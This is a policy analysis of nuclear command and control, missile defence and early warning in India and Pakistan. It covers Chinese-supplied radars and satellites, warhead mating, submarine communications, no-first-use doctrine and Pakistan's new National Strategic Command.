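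Air defence and nuclear retaliation call for very different standards of proof. Suppose an interceptor costs C and would prevent damage of L if the attack is real. Firing makes sense when the probability of a real attack, p, satisfies pL > C, or p > C/L. If, for illustration, the interceptor costs $5 million and the damage would be $5 billion, the threshold is one in a thousand. A good air-defence system should therefore fire at many objects that are probably harmless, provided they are not airliners. A leader considering nuclear retaliation would want something close to certainty. If the network's label of "hostile ballistic missile" reaches him without any indication of its uncertainty, he may treat adequate grounds for firing an interceptor as proof that his country is under attack.

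A South Asian Voices article warns that a fake missile alert could provoke a military response before political leaders understand what has happened, though it gives no case of this happening. The danger depends on what the alert sets off, which makes the offensive half of Sudarshan Chakra more worrying than the interceptors. In Kapoor's scenario, the system traces an incoming missile to its launch point and picks the best weapon to strike the launchers, nearby storage sites and the command centre behind the launch, but a human commander makes the decision. Some Pakistani missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a strike that the computer proposed as a conventional reply could hit part of Pakistan's nuclear force.

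There is a good case that defensive automation makes nuclear war less likely. Firing an interceptor by mistake wastes money but doesn't destroy a city, as a nuclear missile would. Leaders can let a battery commander, or even a computer, fire interceptors without loosening control over nuclear weapons. A defence that protects some command posts and missile bases also gives leaders a reason to ride out an attack, and it might stop a single missile launched by accident. Contributors from India, Pakistan and elsewhere to Topychkanov's 2020 volume agreed that AI could improve early warning, but thought the same advances might make each side doubt that its own weapons would survive.

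How much time missile defence gives a leader to decide depends on how many missiles it has to stop. Kapoor puts Israel's success rate in its 12-day war with Iran at almost 90 per cent. At that rate, if each interception is independent, the chance of stopping all ten missiles in a ten-missile attack is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An Indian prime minister could not count on Delhi surviving such an attack, but could more reasonably count on enough of India's weapons surviving to wait until it was over before retaliating.

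### Whether a shield makes a first strike more tempting

Pakistani strategists have argued for years that missile defence makes an Indian first strike more likely. Their concern is with how a shield works in combination with accurate missiles, since few of them think it could stop Pakistan's whole arsenal. If Pakistan fired all of its roughly 170 warheads and India stopped 70 per cent, about 50 would land. If India first destroyed nine-tenths of them on the ground, Pakistan would have 17 left, and the same shield would let through five. It would also be much less likely to run out of interceptors. (The percentages are illustrative, and both flatter India.)

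Indian writing on the shield gives this argument some support. Kapoor lists missile sites, launchers and leadership command centres among the possible targets for its offensive part, and he expects the shield to allow "a stronger response to any misadventure". In the same book Rahul Wankhede, an analyst at the think tank, observes that American missile defence preserves "freedom of offensive action" by making the United States less vulnerable to retaliation. Pakistanis apply the same logic to India. South Asian Voices adds that air-defence networks now send tracking data to strike forces, which makes it harder to call the networks purely defensive.

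India's case for missile defence starts from its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, since a country that intends to absorb the first blow has a particular need to protect its leaders and its retaliatory force. Kapoor presents the shield as deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. He points out that Pakistan is forming an Army Rocket Force Command and that China has a very large stock of conventional missiles, so India would need better air defences even if nobody in the region had nuclear weapons. He concedes that no system can intercept everything. Even five nuclear explosions in Indian cities would be a catastrophe, so no sane prime minister would start a war expecting the shield to limit the damage to that.

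The Indian reply is convincing about what India could achieve with the equipment it has in 2026. It is less reassuring about a crisis in the 2030s, when India's missile defences may be much larger and Pakistani planners will have to guess how well an Indian leader believes they work. Pakistan can prepare for less than the cost of its own missile defences by building more warheads, including several for each missile, or by dispersing launchers sooner, which adds to the pressure to delegate.

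## Pakistan's warning network and its dependence on China

Pakistan can disperse its launchers in time only if it has early warning that India is preparing to attack. Much of the equipment it would use to detect such preparations comes from China. China has also launched most of Pakistan's recent satellites and, according to an Indian general, passed it intelligence during the fighting of May 2025. Public sources document the equipment much better than the intelligence sharing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) warns that Indian officials' statements about Pakistan's nuclear weapons are often politically motivated and that Pakistani media often embellish the arsenal.

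### Radars and warning aircraft

Pakistan's ground radars come from several suppliers. Quwa (2019), a defence news site that specialises in Pakistan, reported that Jane's Defence Weekly had identified a JY-27A, a long-range Chinese radar, in 2019 satellite images of the M. M. Alam air base. The maker advertises it for finding stealth aircraft, but Quwa adds that it can give some awareness of incoming ballistic missiles. Its range is usually given as about 500 km, a figure that comes from unverified news reports. Two less reliable outlets mention radars made outside China. Inshorts' *PAK Air Force deployed TPS-77 radar near Murid Airbase* covers the American-made TPS-77, and Defence Security Asia gives a claimed range of 350 km for the Pakistani-made AM-350S.

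A radar with a 500 km range gives little warning of a missile launched from deep inside India. On the 13-minute flight from southern India to Karachi, a missile comes within range of a radar at the target only two to three minutes before impact, when it is about 390 km away along the ground and 310 km up. (This uses the flat-Earth formula and assumes a 45-degree launch.) The radar would also have to search almost 40 degrees above the horizon to find the missile.

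Pakistan needs radar aircraft to detect low-flying cruise missiles early, because such missiles stay below a ground radar's horizon until they are close. It mainly uses the Swedish Saab Erieye. According to Indian accounts, India shot one down in May 2025 and hit another on the ground. Kumar (2026), writing in Hindi for the news site Live Hindustan, reports that Pakistan has confirmed neither loss. If the claims are true, Pakistan will find it harder to keep one of these aircraft in the air throughout a crisis.

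### Delivered, offered and rumoured

China supplies most of Pakistan's surface-to-air missiles, and each battery comes with its own radars. *Pakistan inducts Chinese-made air-defense system* (Zhao, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, lists four types already in Pakistani service and adds a fifth, the short-range HQ-17AE. According to The Straits Times' *Pakistan showcases possible China missile system as ties deepen*, Pakistan showed the vehicle in a video in September 2026 without naming it, and the Chinese military's press account then identified it.

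| Equipment | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FM-90, LY-80, HQ-16FE and HQ-9BE air-defence missiles | Delivered | Chinese state media |
| HQ-9/P air-defence missile | Delivered | Reported combat use in May 2025 |
| HQ-17AE air-defence missile | Delivered | Pakistani video, Chinese state media |
| JY-27A radar | Probably delivered in 2019 | Satellite images |
| SLC-12 or SLC-14 radar | Rumoured | Satellite images, model unconfirmed |
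| KJ-500 radar aircraft | Offered | Pakistani government post, later deleted |
| HQ-19 missile-defence system | Offered | The same post |

On 6 June 2025 the Pakistani government announced on X that China had offered it J-35 stealth fighters, KJ-500 radar aircraft and the HQ-19, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles. Breaking Defense (2025) and Kadidal, in *Pakistan announces Chinese J-35 aircraft offer*, described this as an offer, not an order. The government deleted the post five days later, according to Quwa's *Pakistan Announces Major Weapon Systems Offer from China*.

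Later reports go well beyond this. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan set to enter Stealth era* describes an initial arrangement covering all three weapons, but its source is an unnamed aviation website. Army Recognition, a defence news site, simply lists Pakistan as an HQ-19 user. In November 2026, a Bengali-language report from Hindustan Times said that new satellite images might show Chinese long-range radars in Pakistan, perhaps in preparation for the HQ-19. It added that nobody had confirmed the model and that there was no proof of a contract or delivery. There is no good public evidence that Pakistan has ordered the HQ-19 or the KJ-500.

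If China did deliver the HQ-19, its radar might matter more for nuclear command than its interceptors. Army Recognition gives the radar a range of 4,000 km. At that distance, the Earth's curvature would hide everything below about 940 km, so Pakistan could not use the full range against Indian missiles. But even with a range of 2,000 km, the radar could detect a missile on the 13-minute path two to three minutes after launch. Pakistan would then have about ten minutes of warning instead of two or three, enough time for leaders to talk to each other.

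### Why imaging satellites cannot give missile warning

Pakistan put six Earth-observation satellites into orbit between January 2025 and April 2026, according to ThePrint's *Pakistan’s spy satellite network watching India has grown faster than ever* (2026). China launched five of them.

| Satellite | Launched | Rocket | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSAT-1 | January 2025 | American | Images from a very small satellite |
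| PRSC-EO1 | January 2025 | Chinese | Optical images |
| PRSC-S1 (PRSS-2 in ThePrint) | July 2025 | Chinese | High-resolution images |
| HS-1 | October 2025 | Chinese | Hundreds of narrow wavelengths, which can expose camouflage |
| PRSC-EO2 | February 2026 | Chinese | Optical images |
| PRSC-EO3 | April 2026 | Chinese | Optical images |

PRSC-EO3 never goes beyond 38 degrees north or south, according to COMSPOC, an American firm that tracks satellites, whereas most imaging satellites pass near the poles and eventually cover the whole Earth. Its orbit therefore takes it over Pakistan, Kashmir and northern India more often. The retired Indian air marshal Chopra (2026), in *Pakistani Space Program Getting a Chinese Boost*, considers it clearly a military asset. *Pakistan's Recent Satellite Launches* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, replies that countries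 generally design such satellites to cover the areas that matter to them. A satellite that often passes over Pakistan will also pass over much of India, so the orbit alone does not show whether its purpose is military.

These satellites photograph Indian territory too rarely to give missile warning. ThePrint estimates that together they map it at least once every two days. This figure is rough, since an analyst quoted by The Week (2026) gives the same interval for Pakistani and Chinese satellites combined. A base photographed once every two days would have about a one in 360 chance of being photographed during a particular eight-minute missile flight.

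More frequent passes would still leave long gaps in coverage. At PRSC-EO3's height of about 554 km, a satellite circles the Earth in roughly 96 minutes and stays above the horizon of any one place for at most 12. If it passed over an Indian missile base six times a day, it would have the base in view for at most 72 minutes, or 5 per cent of the day. Continuous coverage would take at least 20 such satellites, even if their passes never overlapped. PRSC-EO3 also needs sunlight to take pictures, as NDTV notes, so it cannot take them at night. It carries AI software that processes images on board, according to Quwa's *PRSC-EO3 Completes Pakistan’s Imaging Satellite Constellation*. This may get a finished report to the ground sooner, but it does not shorten the wait for the next pass.

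Pakistan, like India, has no known satellite with the infrared sensors needed to detect missile launches. Its imaging satellites can reveal slower changes, such as launchers having left their garrison or a base having grown.

### Launch data from China

No public evidence shows that China gives Pakistan launch-detection data. The closest thing to a hint is Army Recognition's description of the HQ-19 as part of a network that includes early-warning satellites. The description covers how China operates the system, and an exported HQ-19 could easily come without the satellite link.

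Chinese satellite data would be of little use against missiles fired from near the border. On the route between Sargodha and New Delhi, a satellite would detect a launch at most a minute before a well-placed radar. If a Chinese officer took a minute to check and release the signal, the radar would already have found the missile. On the 13-minute path, a satellite could give about 12 minutes of warning, so a Chinese feed could still be very valuable after a minute's delay.

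BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, broadcasts signals from which a receiver calculates its position and the time. It can guide Pakistani missiles and synchronise clocks across a radar network, but it provides no missile warning. ThePrint repeats an Indian magazine's report that China gave Pakistan access to the more precise military signal in 2018, and that Indian officials believe Pakistan has stopped using GPS. If they are right, Pakistan now depends on China rather than the United States for satellite navigation.

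### The "live inputs" claim

The main claim that China shared intelligence during the fighting comes from Lieutenant General Rahul R. Singh, a deputy chief of India's army. He told an industry conference on 4 July 2025 that Pakistani officers had said they knew a particular Indian "vector" (a weapon or the vehicle that carries it) was primed. He said they had asked India to pull it back during hotline talks between the two armies' heads of operations. Singh concluded that Pakistan "was getting live inputs from China", according to The Week's *China used India-Pak conflict as 'live lab'* (2025). Three days later Pakistan's army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, called Indian claims of outside support "irresponsible and factually incorrect", according to Asia News Network's *Pakistan army chief dismisses ‘factually incorrect’ claims of external input* (2025).

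Singh's conclusion goes further than his evidence. Pakistan could have learned about the weapon from a spy, an intercepted message or commercial satellite images, or its officer could have been guessing. Singh was also responsible for developing the army's capabilities, and he used the episode to argue that India needed to "move fast" in this area.

India's former chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, was much more cautious in August 2026. He distinguished between technical support for Chinese-made equipment, the sale of satellite images and the secret transfer of targeting data. China acknowledged technical support in May 2026, when its state television broadcast interviews with engineers who had worked on site in Pakistan. Chauhan considered this support an ordinary contractual duty. Anyone can buy satellite images. He said that India had no way of knowing whether China had transferred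 targeting data, and called claims about it "speculation". As The Wire points out, Chauhan also had reasons to be tactful, because India was trying to repair relations with China and expected the Chinese president at a summit within weeks.

Chauhan said Pakistan noticed when India moved some of its land-based BrahMos missiles, though he could not tell whether it learned this from satellites or human sources. But he also said Pakistani briefings placed an Indian aircraft-carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its true position. Watching ships is one of the main purposes of China's Yaogan satellites, so this error suggests that Pakistan was not getting everything China could see. The evidence is weak, since what Pakistani officers said in a briefing may not match what their commanders knew.

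Chinese help with equipment is well documented. It is plausible that China also gave Pakistan live intelligence, but independent analysts have not established this. Carnegie Endowment (2025) repeats Singh's view that China backed Pakistan. A US congressional commission's 2026 report attributes the claim about real-time intelligence to Indian defence officials, and China's foreign ministry has neither confirmed nor denied it, according to Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* (2026).

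Singh's account, even if correct, describes intelligence about a weapon that India had not yet fired. Such intelligence can be more dangerous than launch detection, because a report that an Indian missile is ready could lead Pakistan to disperse its launchers or strike first while the two countries are still at peace. But it also allows more time for checking, often hours instead of seconds.

### How dependence could affect a decision

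Modern radar software discards some echoes and labels the rest. If China wrote the software and Pakistan cannot read the code, Pakistani officers may not know what conditions produce a false label. Tianran Xu of Open Nuclear Network told Bloomberg, in the report The Straits Times carried, that the HQ-17A could connect to Chinese command-and-control systems already supplied to Pakistan. The problem may therefore extend beyond single radars to the combined picture. No public source shows how much of this software Pakistan can inspect or change.

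Shared software also makes one radar less useful for confirming another's warning. Suppose each of two radars mislabels one harmless object in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same object once in 10,000 cases, but if the errors come from a shared fault, both will do so once in a hundred. Pakistan's mix of Chinese, Swedish, American and home-made sensors is hard to connect but offers some protection against shared faults.

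Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, warns of automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. She also warns that leaders who suspect someone has manipulated their warning data may act quickly for fear of being paralysed. She is writing about AI and cyberattacks, not Chinese supplies, but a foreign data feed could cause either problem.

Bayes' rule can quantify the effect of trust. Suppose a Chinese feed reports 95 per cent of real launches and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of cases without a launch. Pakistan might instead suspect that China would withhold half of all real warnings and that the false-alarm rate, including deliberate deception, was 1 per cent. The rule then gives the probability of a real attack in two situations.

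| Situation | Trusted feed | Distrusted feed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack thought to be a 1-in-1,000 chance, then the feed reports a launch | 49% | 5% |
| Pakistani radar suggests a 50% chance of attack, but the feed reports nothing | 5% | 35% |

With these illustrative figures, half of the alarms from even a very good feed would be false in the first situation, so the feed could not justify nuclear retaliation by itself. It could be much more useful for preventing mistaken retaliation after a false alarm from Pakistan's own radar. But it would lose most of that value if Pakistan's leaders suspected that China would keep quiet about a real attack, perhaps to stop them from escalating.

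China could also delay or cut off its help. ThePrint cites a precedent from April 2026, when the imaging company Planet Labs withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the US government's request. China could stop a data feed at once, but a radar that Pakistan owns and keeps on its own soil will work for a while without Chinese technicians or spare parts. Chinese companies may also act against Pakistan's interests. IANS's *Chinese AI firm exposes Pakistani defence installations and assets* (2026) relays a report that a Chinese AI company published tracking data on Pakistani bases and naval vessels. However, IANS is an Indian agency, and the episode does not show that the Chinese government approved.

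Pakistan is probably still safer with Chinese radars than without them. With poorer sensors, it would have to act on rumours and send its launchers out sooner, and it could not quickly replace what it buys from China. Relying on China for intelligence about Indian preparations is riskier, because Pakistani leaders might have to decide whether to move nuclear weapons based on a Chinese report whose sources they could not check.

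## India's chain of command and the rising readiness of its forces

For most of its history as a nuclear power, India could not have fired a nuclear missile at short notice because it kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Joining the two, known as mating, took hours and required several organisations to cooperate. Sealed missile canisters and submarines now allow India to keep some weapons ready all the time. The public rules on who may order a launch have barely changed since 2003.

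### The Nuclear Command Authority

On 4 January 2003 the Prime Minister's Office (2003) published a summary of India's nuclear doctrine and a short description of its Nuclear Command Authority, which has two councils. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, the only body that can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The national security adviser, an appointed official, chairs the Executive Council, which advises on decisions and carries out the Political Council's orders.

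The government also approved a commander-in-chief for a new Strategic Forces Command, which would manage and administer the nuclear forces. According to Joseph's *India sets up Strategic Forces Command* (2003), the command would for the time being report to the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, made up of the heads of the three armed services. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted that parts of this structure might already have existed in secret.

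The announcement did not name the Political Council's other members or explain whether the prime minister could act without them. It also mentioned "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities" but did not describe them. The phrase could mean a list of ministers who would replace a dead prime minister, a second route for orders if an attack cuts the first, or both. The doctrine reserves the decision to retaliate for civilian political leaders, so the alternates are probably civilians too, at least on paper. An advisory board's 1999 draft doctrine, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, gave authority to the prime minister "or the designated successor(s)". The 2003 announcement left out those words, and the public still does not know who the successors are.

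Secrecy helps protect the successors from a decapitation attack, but officers who receive an order must know that the minister giving it is entitled to do so. They may never have dealt with that minister, and they might have to confirm the minister's authority while Delhi's communications are failing.

Neither the announcement nor any other official text shows whether Indian warheads carry permissive action links (coded locks) or who would hold the codes. This mattered less while the warheads were in storage, because officers did not have warheads to fire.

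### From separate storage to sealed canisters

By most accounts, India divided each weapon among three custodians. The atomic energy department held the plutonium cores, DRDO held the rest of the warhead, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. This gave civilians firm control without needing electronic locks. But an attack on the storage sites or the roads between them might have prevented the parts from being brought together.

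A canisterised missile is stored in and fired from a sealed tube that protects it from dust and damp. Fitting the warhead later would mean opening the tube, so it makes sense to fit it before the tube is sealed. According to a South Asian Voices article, launch time falls from hours to minutes. Canisters do not prove that India has fitted warheads to its missiles, since satellite photographs show only the outside of the tube.

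The table below groups Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 by how easily India could store each weapon ready to fire.

| Weapons | Launchers | Warheads | Suited to long storage with the warhead fitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft bombs | 48 | 48 | No |
| Prithvi-II and Agni-I to Agni-IV missiles | 80 | 80 | No, these missiles have no canister |
| Agni-V missiles | 8 | 24 | Yes, in canisters |
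| K-15 submarine missiles | One submarine | 12 | Yes, in launch tubes |
| Warheads for future missiles | – | 26 | Depends on the missile |

Only 36 of the 190 warheads, or about 19 per cent, belong to systems now in service that are suited to keeping warheads permanently mated to missiles. The share will grow when India deploys the Agni-P, a canisterised missile with a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km. Kristensen and Korda expect deployment in 2027.

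### Three submarines and one working missile

India commissioned its third ballistic-missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026, according to Indian press reports summarised in *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (Clarke, 2026). The government has not announced the commissioning, although Defence Minister Rajnath Singh posted the boat's name that day with a remark about power. Dinakar Peri of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Clarke, explains that a navy needs at least three submarines to keep one always on patrol, because the other two will be in maintenance or in transit.

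India has three missile submarines, but only the first, INS Arihant, carries a missile that is in service, the K-15. The Arihant can hold up to 12 K-15s, but their range is 700 km and Islamabad is more than 1,000 km from the sea, so it cannot reach the city. The other two boats are meant to carry the K-4, which is not yet in service. Its range of 3,500 km would just reach Beijing from the northern Bay of Bengal. The second boat, INS Arighaat, has test-fired the K-4 twice, most recently in December 2025, but Kristensen and Korda think the missile probably needs more tests. A September 2026 table reprinted in Indian Defense News' *India May Have Enough Plutonium For Up To 225 Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still gives 2027 as the K-4's deployment date. India's fourth submarine should also enter service that year. The third and fourth boats have eight launch tubes each, twice as many as each of the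 first two.

India cannot maintain a continuous nuclear patrol until the K-4 is ready, because the Arihant would have to stay at sea without a break, which no submarine can do. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, describes India's patrols as occasional, unlike the continuous ones of Britain and France. Kristensen and Korda also call them occasional.

### The claim that India mates warheads in peacetime

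The main claims about India mating warheads with delivery systems come from one overlapping group of analysts. In September 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced an estimate by Kristensen, Korda and two colleagues in which India appeared to be "pre-mating" some weapons to increase its readiness. In their 2026 count for SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda went further and estimated that India may have started to place about 12 warheads on one submarine during occasional patrols. According to India's World, every earlier SIPRI yearbook had counted India's whole arsenal as stored. It adds that the defence ministry has not confirmed any of these claims.

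Kristensen and Korda infer the change from India's use of canisters and its submarine patrols, and they attach "considerable uncertainty" to the result. The inference is stronger for the submarine, because its crew can't collect warheads at sea and must leave port with them to deter anybody. But India could be rehearsing with unarmed missiles, which would look the same from outside. The figure of 12 warheads matches a full load of K-15 missiles on the Arihant, so it probably comes from counting missile spaces rather than from any sighting of warheads.

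A press account of the Federation's September 2026 estimate seems to contradict the SIPRI figure. Outlook India's *India's Nuclear Stockpile Estimated At 190 Warheads* reports that none of India's warheads count as deployed and that about 178 of the 190 are in reserve or storage. The other 12 match the number the submarine is thought to carry, so Outlook India may have misread a table.

Commentators in both countries dropped the caveats. Zahir Kazmi, an adviser at the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, wrote that the yearbook "vindicates" his claim that India had moved to mating warheads with missiles in peacetime. StratNews Global, the Indian outlet that reported his reaction, treated the estimate as recognition that India had a boat on patrol with warheads aboard. A Pakistani official benefits from portraying India as the first to raise the readiness of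 its forces, and Indian commentators like to describe their deterrent as complete. The public evidence makes it plausible that India sometimes arms one submarine, but the evidence for warheads on land-based missiles is much weaker.

### What a submarine on patrol requires

Seawater blocks most radio signals. A signal of frequency f, in hertz, loses about 63 per cent of its strength every δ metres, where δ ≈ 252/√f for typical seawater. At 10 megahertz, an ordinary shortwave frequency, δ is 8 cm. At 18 kilohertz, in the very-low-frequency (VLF) band that navies use for submarines, it is 1.9 metres. The VLF signal is about 200 times weaker at a depth of 10 metres than just below the surface, and about 40,000 times weaker at 20 metres. A submarine must therefore come fairly close to the surface or trail an aerial there to receive the signal, which restricts its movement and makes it easier to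 find.

Very low frequency (VLF) radio carries at most a few hundred bits a second, which is enough for a short coded order. Submarines can receive VLF signals but not send them, because a transmitter needs an aerial far too large for a submarine. India has a VLF station in southern Tamil Nadu, INS Kattabomman, and began building another in Telangana in 2024. An enemy knows where such stations are. The United States keeps aircraft that can transmit to submarines if it loses its ground stations, but India is not publicly known to have any.

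The captain must authenticate an order without asking for confirmation, because transmitting could reveal the boat's position. The submarine therefore has to leave port with the means of checking codes, which must stay valid for the whole patrol. If India's leaders suspect during the patrol that someone has stolen the codes, they have to replace them over the same slow link or risk the crew rejecting a real order.

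A crew with mated weapons on board also has physical control of them. British submarine crews can fire without an unlocking code from shore, whereas American crews need an outside code to open a safe that holds a launch key. India faces the same always/never dilemma and keeps its choice of method secret. If its crews need an outside code, India could give the code to several command posts to reduce the risk of losing everyone who can send it. If four posts each had an independent 50 per cent chance of surviving, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one survived.

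Finally, a submarine captain needs orders for a loss of contact. Radio silence is weak evidence of a nuclear attack. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 5 per cent chance that a fault, sabotage or conventional missiles will silence the transmitters, and a 0.5 per cent chance that a nuclear attack will. A captain who hears nothing should put the chance of a nuclear attack at one in eleven. Indian doctrine requires both that a nuclear attack has happened and that the Political Council has authorised a response. The captain might establish the first by listening to foreign broadcasts, but he could have the council's authority only if it had given him a standing order before he sailed. No public source shows whether Indian captains carry such an order.

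### A proposed new type of control

The July 2026 South Asian Voices article argues that India and China no longer fit Arceneaux and Feaver's category of assertive control. It proposes a new type, the "Segmented-Delegative Assertive Control System", as a stage between assertive and delegative control. Leaders in this system keep tight political control of nuclear use in general but give some parts of the force "quasi-delegated authority or the physical ability" to launch if an enemy tries to kill the leadership.

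Arceneaux and Feaver give each country one label, but a submarine crew at sea and an Agni-II unit without warheads pose very different control problems. If Kristensen and Korda are right, about 6 per cent of India's warheads are kept under different physical arrangements from the rest.

The evidence that India has delegated any authority is much thinner. The article relies on two official sources: the 2003 announcement, which refers to alternate chains of command, and the 1999 draft doctrine, which refers to a system with "requisite flexibility and responsiveness". Both are too old to show a recent change. The author also reasons that a submarine must have either delegated authority or the physical ability to launch after a first strike. That is true, but it does not show that the captain has any authority of his own, because every armed submarine has the physical ability once any locks are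 open. The author acknowledges that India may keep political control through locks, and warns that the type rests largely on developments still under way.

The article also suggests that India's system would become delegative if it deployed all its warheads in peacetime, but a mated warhead that needs a code from Delhi is still under assertive control. Applying the new label with confidence would require knowing whether an Indian crew can fire without an outside code and what its orders are if it loses contact with Delhi. Both are secret. The label describes a possible Indian system and is not evidence that India has adopted one.

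### Why delegation and communications come before AI

When India stored its warheads apart from its missiles, it gained little from sending orders quickly. Suppose that preparing a missile took six hours and obtaining a valid order took 30 minutes. Obtaining the order in five minutes instead would have cut the total time by 6 per cent. If a canister reduces preparation to ten minutes, the same improvement cuts the total by 63 per cent. Ready weapons therefore give India much more reason to invest in faster links, protected command posts and officials who are always within reach.

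Higher readiness strengthens the case for delegating authority to missile crews. While warheads were in storage, India's leaders could put off deciding how much to trust a crew, because it had no nuclear weapon to fire. Once a warhead is fitted, they have to decide in advance which locks the crew can open and what it should do if the leaders are dead. For a submarine, they must decide this before every armed patrol.

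Artificial intelligence would not solve either problem. An undetected submarine can wait for days before retaliating, so software that saves a few seconds adds almost nothing. A program on board would have no more radio contact than the captain, and no better way to determine whether Delhi still existed. AI could still play a supporting role by helping engineers maintain the boat or operators pick a faint signal out of noise.

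Land-based canisterised missiles could later create a demand for AI. They are vulnerable to attack, so if India could fire them within minutes, some officers might want to launch on warning, especially against Chinese missiles, which have longer flight times. Automated warning would then be very important. But India would first need fast, reliable communications with its leaders. Launch on warning would also be hard to justify under India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because no nuclear weapon would have exploded yet.

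### No first use and pre-emption

India's 2003 doctrine allows nuclear use only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or forces anywhere, or for a major chemical or biological attack. The pledge had Indian critics from the beginning. The National Security Advisory Board had urged the government to reconsider it, but Defence Minister George Fernandes refused, arguing that India could already strike back adequately, according to Dawn's *New Delhi to stay with N-doctrine*. In August 2019, Rajnath Singh said India had kept to the policy so far, but what happened in future would depend on circumstances. The government has since told Parliament that India remains committed to the policy, according to The Tribune's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads, says US report*.

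*India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), by Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, makes the best-known case that India might be moving away from its no-first-use pledge. They argue that if Pakistan used a small nuclear weapon against Indian troops, India's promised massive retaliation would invite Pakistan to destroy Indian cities with its remaining weapons. An Indian leader might therefore prefer to destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces first. Clary and Narang cite statements by serving and retired officials, including Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, who wrote in 2016 that India might find it useful to strike first if it were certain that an enemy was about to launch. They also note that India was acquiring more accurate missiles, better surveillance and missile defences, all of which a disarming strike would need.

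Defenders of India's no-first-use pledge reply that retired officials do not make policy and that the equipment has other uses. India needs long-range missiles for China, and better surveillance also helps a country that intends only to retaliate. The Indian scholar Rajesh Rajagopalan argues that first use makes sense for a state that faces conventional defeat or can disarm its enemy in a single strike, and that India is in neither position.

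Kristensen and Korda count 126 launchers for Pakistan's land-based nuclear missiles. Even if India had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of destroying them all, before counting any aircraft. Clary and Narang also think destroying the whole force in one strike would be exceptionally difficult. Their stronger argument is that India could cause an arms race or a panic in a crisis merely by making Pakistan fear such a strike.

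The 2026 claims about mating add little to the case for pre-emption. A dozen submarine-launched short-range missiles that cannot reach Islamabad are poorly suited to disarming Pakistan but are a reasonable, if limited, reserve for retaliation. Canisterised Agni-Ps would be more worrying, because India could fire them quickly and their range suits targets in Pakistan. Pakistan will not be able to tell from outside whether these missiles carry warheads. If its planners assume they do, they can no longer count on hours of warning and will have more reason to give their own crews usable weapons early in a crisis.

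## Pakistan's chain of command and launch authority for battlefield weapons

Pakistan's official position is that only the National Command Authority (NCA), a body of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, will ever decide to use a nuclear weapon, not crews in the field. This claim is hardest to believe for the Nasr, a truck-mounted missile with a range of 60 to 70 km, because Pakistan would have to fire it from fairly close to an advancing Indian army.

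### The authority and the officers who serve it

General Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's military ruler, announced the National Command Authority (NCA) in February 2000. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes how it works in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019). The prime minister and the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, finance and interior sit with four military chiefs, so civilians have a majority of one. One committee, with the foreign minister as deputy chairman, guides the deployment and use of the weapons. Another, with a senior officer as deputy chairman, oversees their development.

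The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) is the NCA's secretariat. A three-star army general heads it, and its staff includes more than 100 officers from all three services. It plans nuclear operations, guards the stored warheads, controls their movement and handles arms-control diplomacy. It also administers the atomic energy commission, the space agency and the main weapons laboratories, according to NTI's *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)*. The army, navy and air force each have a strategic force command, which trains crews and looks after missiles and aircraft but does not control their use.

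In Khan's account, a launch order would start at the National Command Centre, where the leaders see a single picture built from the three services' sensors. If the NCA decided to use a weapon, SPD would send the order over a network separate from the one for conventional forces and release the codes that make the warhead work. The missile unit would then insert the codes and fire, and the army commander fighting in the same sector would have no say. It is not publicly known whether the prime minister could order a launch against the generals' advice, or whether they could launch without him.

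The civilian majority probably means little in practice. Khan writes that the military has effectively run Pakistan's nuclear command since 1977, including under several elected governments. When the president and prime minister both resigned in 1993, the departing president handed all nuclear decisions to the army chief. Musharraf's 2007 ordinance on the NCA allowed its chairman to delegate any of his powers to the head of SPD or "such person as he may deem appropriate". This provision is not evidence that any chairman has delegated the power to order a launch.

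### The 27th amendment and the new commander

Pakistan changed the top of its nuclear chain of command in November 2025. The 27th constitutional amendment, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Twenty-seventh Amendment Act, 2025* (2025), gave the army chief the additional post of Chief of the Defence Forces and abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, to whom SPD had reported. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) gives the commander a renewable three-year term and bars the courts from reviewing the appointment, but neither law defines the commander's duties.

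The post of Commander National Strategic Command stayed empty for eight months. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Aamer Raza, then chief of the army's general staff, on 24 July 2026 (Geo News, *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command*, 2026). Raza took office three days later (The Express Tribune, *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office as the first Commander National Strategic*, 2026). Banerji, who used to run the Pakistan desk of India's foreign intelligence agency, infers in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief* (2026) that the heads of SPD and of the army's strategic force command will report to Raza.

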